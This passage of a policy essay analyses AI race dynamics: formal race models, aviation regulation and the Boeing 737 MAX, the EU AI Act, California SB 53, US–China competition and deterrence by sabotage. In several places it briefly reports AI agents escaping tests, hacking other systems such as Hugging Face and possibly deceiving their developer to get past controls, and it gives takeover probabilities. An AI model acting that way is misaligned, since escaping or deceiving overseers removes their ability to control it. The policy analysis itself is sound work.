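In Gan's model, rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. At Gan's chosen values, they do not react to a small act of restraint. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps anyway, they would respond by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about how rivals respond, but both models imply that one leader's decision changes the risk.

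### The accord and open publication

In Gan's model, the White House accord does not slow the labs, because they can still choose their research share and gain as much from speed as before. But if the accord led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs, feeling safer, did not also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

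The 54 percent is not a forecast, since the accord does not require any particular amount of safety research. The figure also exposes a weakness in Gan's model, which does not count revenue during the takeoff period towards labs' payoffs. Labs in the model therefore lose nothing by putting 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into capabilities, leaving none for customers. Real labs need that revenue to pay for their chips, which probably restrains them somewhat.

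Open publication, at least in an ideal form, slows the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so there is no race. Each lab's research also brings every lab closer to the danger, so a lab considering more research weighs the whole hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner. At the margin, it makes the same trade-off as the industry would.

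Openness might speed up AI in practice, as people usually expect. A lab that publishes late gets a head start, and a lab can still compete using findings it keeps private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything the labs publish. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model does not cover the danger that published methods would help someone build a weapon. Embedded evaluators avoid some of these problems because they can tell rivals how capable a lab's models are without revealing how it made them. They would help labs trust each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they would not end the contest.

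### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It gives a takeoff of a year and a half, a 75 percent chance of AI takeover and three leading companies "for the sake of example", and says that the group is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also suggests that a system of outside risk assessment could cut the chance of takeover to about 40 percent. Gan instead applies that 40 percent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and uses it to calculate how much a month of research improves safety. If research did not improve safety, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

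Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the model's other forces don't explain. Labs might instead race because, for example, their leaders believe the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable dangers. A leader who believes those figures would run a very different lab from one who believes 75 percent, even in the same market, which supports the weak version.

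Some of the results hold when the inputs change. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, but the contest then accounts for less than half of the gap on average. The calibration fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes labs settle at 50 percent. Those periods include part of the 9-to-18-month range of median forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the calibration's own source. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as hard as they can.

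Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that each lab picks one research share for the whole period. Labs cannot respond when a rival cheats, so they cannot sustain a pledge by threatening to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can make that threat, and in the middle region their agreement holds without a government. AI Futures Project makes a similar point in a footnote about voluntary risk limits. Once every lab trusted the same risk assessments, they could step down gradually together, but any one of them could send the rest back to racing.

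Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result also depends on demanding conditions. The model has only two firms, and both know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold lies. Real labs know much less, as Anthropic found when it tested its own models. If one firm estimated the hazard at 4 percent a year and the other at 7.5 percent, the first would rather race than pace, whatever the other promised. The second would then race too, although it would have paced with a partner that shared its estimate.

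## Rules that bind every competitor: airliners and AI law

Two labs that disagree about the danger of AI may never agree to slow down, but a law can bind them both whatever they believe. Commercial aviation has worked this way for decades. Boeing and Airbus compete hard for the same customers, but neither can sell an airliner until a government has certified it.

### How flying became safer

Commercial jets' fatal accident rate fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than 5 in 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Estimates in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* show that the risk to passengers then kept falling for half a century.

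| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

Deaths can still be high in a single year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, though two crashes caused most of them.

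A falling accident rate doesn't prove that companies took more care, because better engines and collision warnings would have made careless airlines safer too. But it is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom. A rough test came in 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety rules. The change made competition much fiercer, but the worldwide risk of dying on a flight still halved from one decade to the next.

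Differences between countries also suggest that rules matter. MIT News reports that the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 as those with the best. Airlines in both groups buy many of their aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Regulation probably explains part of the gap, though poorer countries also tend to have worse airports and older aircraft.

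### Why manufacturers and airlines take care

A manufacturer cannot get an aircraft to market sooner by skipping a required test, because nobody may fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft. Its rivals have to pass the same tests, so doing them properly puts it at little disadvantage.

After an airliner crashes, public investigators look for the cause. When an Air France jet fell into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years searching for the fuselage. Regulators can then order every airline to fix the problem, so one operator's failure can lead to mandatory changes for all the others, as *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes. Staff can also report problems anonymously and without punishment, so analysts hear about many dangers before anyone dies, as the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains.

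IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023. African countries completed the fewest, 19 percent, and had the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed the most, 81 percent, and had the second-highest accident rate, so completing reports is not enough to keep accident rates low.

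Crashes are also very expensive for the companies involved, which face lawsuits and fines and can lose passengers and airline customers. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed people in the industry to find out whether competition was making aviation careless about automation. He found a gentle race to the top instead, as Gupta reports in *Research summary* (2020). Companies were trying AI in route planning and maintenance first, and slow certification kept AI out of the flight controls.

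Hunt also found that the industry discourages companies from competing on safety, because any crash makes people more afraid to fly. Airbus once ran an advertisement implying its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, and withdrew it after airlines protested. So each company has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, which makes aviation more like the assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma.

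### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that used up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told staff he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, called Boeing to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with new engines.

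The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an estimate that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion and developing a new aircraft about $10 billion. Boeing also told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the two. The project's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". The committee found that this goal kept some safety features off the aircraft.

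The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and a Boeing engineer questioned this in 2015. When MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about the test, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

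On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

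### How competition weakened the rule

In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff concluded that the MAX complied with the rules, but Boeing had a large influence on how the agency applied them. The FAA let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf, which is practical because they know the aircraft best. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation* (2020), lists several cases in which these employees failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. According to the report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing avoided closer scrutiny and extra pilot training by not classifying MCAS as critical to safety.

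A rule that binds every competitor is supposed to stop a company from gaining by cutting corners. It works less well when a company under competitive pressure can pressure its regulator in turn. The formal models of such rules leave this out because they assume perfect enforcement.

The case supports the weak version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices, but not the strong one. Airbus's new aircraft explains why Boeing chose a quick update and why it was so anxious about training costs. It doesn't explain why MCAS used one sensor when a second was already on board. Boeing later connected MCAS to both sensors and recommended simulator training, so it could have done both earlier. It also spent $43.1 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019, about 14 times the estimated cost of developing the MAX, so it had enough money to have some choice about how careful to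 be.

The committee, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, puts much of the blame on Boeing's culture. Current and former employees said that financial goals had gradually displaced engineering ones after a merger in 1997. Federal investigators had found similar faults in the certification of Boeing's earlier 787 after its batteries caught fire in 2013. This suggests that the problem went beyond a panicked response to the A320neo.

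Airbus is the obvious comparison. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists one A320neo-family aircraft lost in a fatal accident, or 0.04 per million departures, and two MAXs, or 0.27 per million. Three accidents are too few to prove much. Airbus had also moved first, so it was not under the same pressure to catch up.

The rules eventually worked, but only after two fatal crashes. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, Europe followed a day later, and the FAA gave in on 13 March. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes* that the grounding and its aftermath cost Boeing billions of dollars. Foreign regulators could make up for some of the FAA's failure because Boeing needed their markets too.

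### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Developers can release a frontier model without government certification. Certification would also be harder to design for AI than for aircraft. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, and a review that long would outlast many generations of AI models. Engineers also know roughly what keeps an aircraft in the air, whereas Anthropic struggled to tell whether its own models had become dangerous.

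AI also lacks public investigation. OpenAI published details of its agents' escapes in 2026, but the company itself decided what to investigate and what to reveal. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies are so opaque that outsiders often cannot tell whether their safety claims are true. An evaluator with regular access could help, though the MAX shows how easily people who work inside a company and depend on it can stop acting for the regulator.

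Liability could give AI companies a strong reason to prevent ordinary harms, since injured customers can sue. It is a weaker deterrent to catastrophes, because a company worth $100 billion can lose at most that much. Such a company has no financial reason to treat a $10 trillion disaster as any worse than one that bankrupts it.

Customers notice an aircraft crash, but not a small risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Airlines also learned from failures that were terrible but limited. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents involving commercial jets since 1959. AI developers can learn from small accidents too, but people might not be able to recover from the worst kind.

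### When firms invest in safety without a rule

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety the market would provide by itself for less severe AI failures. In the model, one lab sells access to an AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice. The lab and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training.

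Suppose the agencies do most of this training. The amount of useful safety data behind each agency's chatbot is then:

*x* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here *b* measures how costly accidents are, *A* is how strongly an agency's profits depend on its costs, λ is the price of data, and β is how quickly data reduces accidents. If β = 1, doubling the data halves the remaining accidents. To get twice as much safety data, a regulator would then have to make accidents four times as costly.

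Competition makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, and it ignores their losses. With β = 1 and fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), two agencies each use about 15 percent more data than would maximise those profits, and five agencies each use about 53 percent more.

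That is a kind of race to the top, but it doesn't mean that having more competitors leads to more care. In the same example, each of the five agencies uses about 17 percent less data than each of the two, because it sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

The lab may invest too little, because its training helps every agency and it can charge for only part of the benefit. If it captures half the benefit through flat fees, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount, it will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. A minimum safety standard would raise that amount, though a very strict one could drive the lab out of the market.

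Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his main model has only one lab, so it cannot show what happens when labs race each other. It supports the limited conclusion that companies will pay to prevent failures that drive customers away.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

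These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

It is unclear how much of AI development the Act covers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage at which OpenAI's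 worst known accident happened.

Another part of the Act resembles aircraft certification more closely. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, though in many cases they may do the check themselves. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Technical standards were running late, but European leaders were also worried about falling behind in AI. Competition with other places can weaken even a rule that binds every company in Europe.

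### California's Senate Bill 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (text of the bill in AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risks.

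| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's Senate Bill 53, large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| By the time of release | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Publish a framework and a summary of the model's risks |
| During development | Tell the Commission once a model is certain to cross the threshold; other duties are in dispute | Regularly send the state a summary of risks from using models internally |
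| Government approval before release | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The California law requires a company to follow a framework that the company writes itself. A developer may loosen the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would therefore have been legal if it met those conditions. The law would mainly catch a company that broke its promises secretly.

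The computing threshold may also be too high. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan counts operations as the law does, the law's duties for new models would not apply to most of them. The European threshold is a tenth as high and would cover many more. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

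Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the AI industry learns much less from near misses than aviation does. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, although the state will publish an anonymized summary each year.

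Earlier versions of the bill were stricter, and a California Assembly analysis describes a requirement for outside audits from 2030 that the final law omits. Anthropic supported the bill, according to another Assembly analysis, while several technology industry groups opposed it or wanted changes. A lab that already publishes a framework has little to lose if the law requires its rivals to publish one too.

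### What a breach costs

According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 20 minutes, so a hundred violations would cost it less than a day and a half of revenue. A lab that cared only about money would break its framework and pay the fine if that let it release a model two days sooner and the release raised its revenue substantially.

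The largest European fine is 3 percent of a year's turnover, or about 11 days of revenue for any large company. Suppose a lab could avoid a six-week delay by breaking the law. If the delay would cost it more than about a quarter of its revenue over those six weeks, the fine would be cheaper, even if the lab were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one half, the threshold would fall to about an eighth.

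Removing a model from the market could hurt a lab much more than a fine. A lab that made a fifth of its sales in Europe would lose as much from an eight-week ban there as from the maximum fine, and more from a longer ban. The grounding of the MAX shows how powerful this sanction can be. Whether AI companies fear it will depend on whether they think the Commission would use it against a popular product.

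A lab that breaks a law risks more than a fine. Its employees may refuse to take part or may report it, and its customers may leave. These laws probably encourage labs to keep testing and publishing. But even the largest fine in California or Europe would not by itself cancel the gain from winning a close race.

### Washington and the states

The federal government could override California's law through preemption, the principle that valid federal law takes priority over state law. Opponents of state AI laws say that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules and that the burden would help China. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal a state law, so opponents still need to persuade judges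 or Congress.

The argument for common rules supports a single federal law, because it would bind every American developer equally. California's law already allows the state to let developers follow federal standards for reporting incidents instead of its own, if the federal standards are at least as strict. But preempting state laws without a federal replacement would leave the labs with little beyond the voluntary White House accord.

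### Moving away, and exporting the rules

Critics of AI regulation argue that strict rules will drive development elsewhere. Many American firms do incorporate in Delaware because its laws are convenient, and Gupta's summary of Hunt calls the resulting pressure to relax standards the "Delaware effect".

Moving its head office would not exempt a lab from the EU's AI Act, though, because the Act's duties depend on where the lab sells its models. California's definitions don't mention where a developer is based either. Few labs would give up European customers to avoid publishing a document, but some might if a rule delayed them by a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against a strict speed limit than against the laws now in force.

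Supporters of regulation reply that rules in large markets spread to other places, which scholars call the "California effect" or the "Brussels effect". A company that has to meet a strict standard in one big market may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere. This seems most likely for duties that apply during training, since a lab usually trains a model once and sells it around the world. It is less likely for duties that apply at release, because a lab can launch a model in America first and in Europe a few months later, so its rivals would still feel pressure to keep up.

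Exported rules also do not bind developers that do not need the market, such as a military laboratory or a company with enough customers at home. Aviation has less of this problem because airliners have to land in other countries, which can refuse them entry.

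## The United States' lead over China

American and European laws do little to constrain a Chinese lab that sells mostly at home, so some people who worry about AI hope for a decisive American lead. If American labs are far enough ahead of Chinese ones, they can use part of their lead to work on safety and still finish first. In the 2013 race model, too, the leader takes more care as its lead grows.

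### From winning first to talking now

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, to give its owner complete military dominance. He compared this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

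Aschenbrenner thought a country with a two-year lead could give up part of it for safety, for example by stopping for six months at a dangerous stage or moving much of its computing power to safety research. A country with a two-month lead would almost certainly keep racing. He had little faith in treaties. Cold War agreements left each side with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained little, but a country that secretly broke an agreement on superintelligence might gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

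Dario Amodei's 2026 plan is for the United States to keep its lead over China and pursue talks before the race is won. In November he wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which restrict sales of advanced chips. His company, Anthropic, had already argued in *2028* (2026) that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage, and that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

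Amodei also said that any slowdown by American labs should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary. He thinks that if they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American labs had avoided, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

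The size of the lead limits how much time American labs can gain by slowing down. Suppose they are six months ahead and both sides normally move at the same speed. If the American labs halve their speed, the Chinese labs catch up after twelve months, when the Americans have reached a level they would otherwise have reached after six. The slowdown has given them six extra months. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains the same six months in total. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, which is more than a lead of a few months would allow.

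The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would continue at the same pace if American labs slowed down. But if Chinese labs stay close partly by copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

### How large the lead is

In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and called such estimates uncertain. By December the best models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run) were Chinese, but they still trailed the strongest American models by some months. Reuters reported in November 2026 that American officials thought the gap had narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

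The usual way to measure the lead is to count the months from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches its test scores, so the result depends on when companies release their models. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, so a Chinese lab that matched it two months after release would look two months behind when it was really six. This method can also overstate the lead if an American lab has trained its model on the kinds of question that the tests contain.

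In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination, since factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter in a war. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

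### Chips, and the ways around the controls

Chinese executives have confirmed that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. These statements are better evidence than claims by American labs, which gain commercially when their Chinese rivals run short of chips.

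The controls do not fully stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips, however. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that officials cannot track large numbers of chips, and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries.

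The US government has also loosened its own export rules. On 13 January 2026 it began to judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 is just below the best American chips. Sellers must certify that their exports will not materially delay American orders, but the change still gives up some of the US lead in exchange for sales.

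The importance of chips is also less certain than it was. Anthropic wrote in May that most gains in AI had historically come from using more computing power. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better methods had been the main source of gains in recent years, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Both can be true, since labs need chips to test new methods. But a rival can copy a method without the chips used to find it. Aschenbrenner thought the essentials of a training recipe could be explained in a one-hour call.

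### Distillation and published weights

To distil a stronger model, a lab needs an account but not the model's weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab gets some of the stronger model's skill without paying for all the research behind it.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic says labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions, and calls this industrial espionage. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. Labs everywhere use it, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms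 restrict using it to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's view has some Chinese support, including from a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves labs from building their own data. Neither side has published figures that would settle the question. A lab that only copies another model's answers is unlikely to get far past that model, so distillation better explains how Chinese labs stay close than how they could take the lead.

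Published weights make copying easier still, because a rival can examine and retrain the model itself. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that one Chinese model had essentially the same design as Meta's freely available Llama 2. By late 2026, American companies were doing much of the borrowing. Two House committee chairs complained in November that Airbnb, DoorDash and other American companies were building on Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. This use of Chinese models threatens American AI developers' sales more than their lead in capability. Published weights also matter for safety, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

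### Whether China is racing for the same thing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The official priorities that Anthropic describes fit this judgement fairly well. Beijing's "AI+" programme promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and Beijing is also keen on robots. By contrast, a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental work.

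There is also evidence that China is racing. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its army buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Its leading labs are also trying to build the most capable models they can. Most likely, the companies are in the same race as the American labs, while the government mostly wants AI that is useful and widespread. The government's priorities could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence would do.

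*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described his motives. Liu expected AI to take over his speciality within a year, but saw no point in slowing down because other companies would carry on. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, and thought leaving it in Anthropic's hands would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

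Liu fears Anthropic much as Amodei fears the Chinese government. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and hold it back at the same time.

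This hostility matters in the 2013 model, where a lead is decisive if it is larger than the enmity between the teams. A campaign for a bigger lead is therefore partly self-defeating if it makes the rival more hostile. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but supporters of export controls should weigh it against the months that the controls gain.

Anthropic's best reason for wanting to stay ahead is that Chinese labs seem to take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices, though the labs also work under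 different laws and serve different customers.

### Would the leader spend its lead on care?

The United States has a lead over China, but individual companies decide how fast to build AI. Suppose the best American lab is eight months ahead of China and one month ahead of another American lab. It can slow down by only one month before the other American lab overtakes it. The American labs could use the remaining seven months for safety only if they all slowed down together.

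*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the American industry as a few unrestrained companies racing for market share and investors' money. Export controls do nothing to restrain that domestic race. The decisive-lead argument therefore also needs a common rule for American companies, which is why coordination among democratic countries' labs is a separate step in Amodei's plan. Without such a rule, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead may never apply, because it would have to be far ahead of its American competitors too.

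OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and Anthropic postponed a stage of training by at least six weeks. Together, these delays have so far used up less than half of the American lead, if that lead is six months. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a discouraging precedent, because the government used those four years to build more bombs.

Anthropic replies that in a close race with China, companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That is plausible, and it means a lead could also make a domestic law easier to pass. But the United States has been ahead throughout, and Congress has still not passed such a law. President Trump has sought to extend the lead. A larger lead would weaken the excuse that regulation helps China, but it would not give politicians or companies a reason to stop using that excuse.

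### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

If that is right, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. America could avoid this only in three cases. The rival might not have noticed the danger, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no margin for safety. A rival could also keep up by stealing the work, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

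The same premises imply that the technology would be harder to control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that nobody else could keep up, and that speed would also leave little time to develop safeguards. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army could also overthrow the government at home, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

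Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their table appears to give the payoffs for unequal choices in the wrong order, because read in the usual way it makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. With those two swapped, it matches their description:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
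| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Whether weak checks are enough depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is, and governments tend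 to trust their own engineers.

Someone can also reject the premises of Katzke and Futerman's argument. Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage instead. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But Anthropic's view is in tension with Amodei's warning that China could dominate democracies militarily if it pulled ahead, because more of Katzke and Futerman's argument applies when a lead is more decisive.

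### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals would stop a country's bid for dominance before it succeeded. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival close to superintelligence would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this should deter every government from making such a bid.

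An attack under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would destroy a rival's AI project pre-emptively, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat of a MAIM attack is credible because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most labs have poor security, and rivals could block the supply of chips for months. The clearest trigger for an attack would be fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without people.

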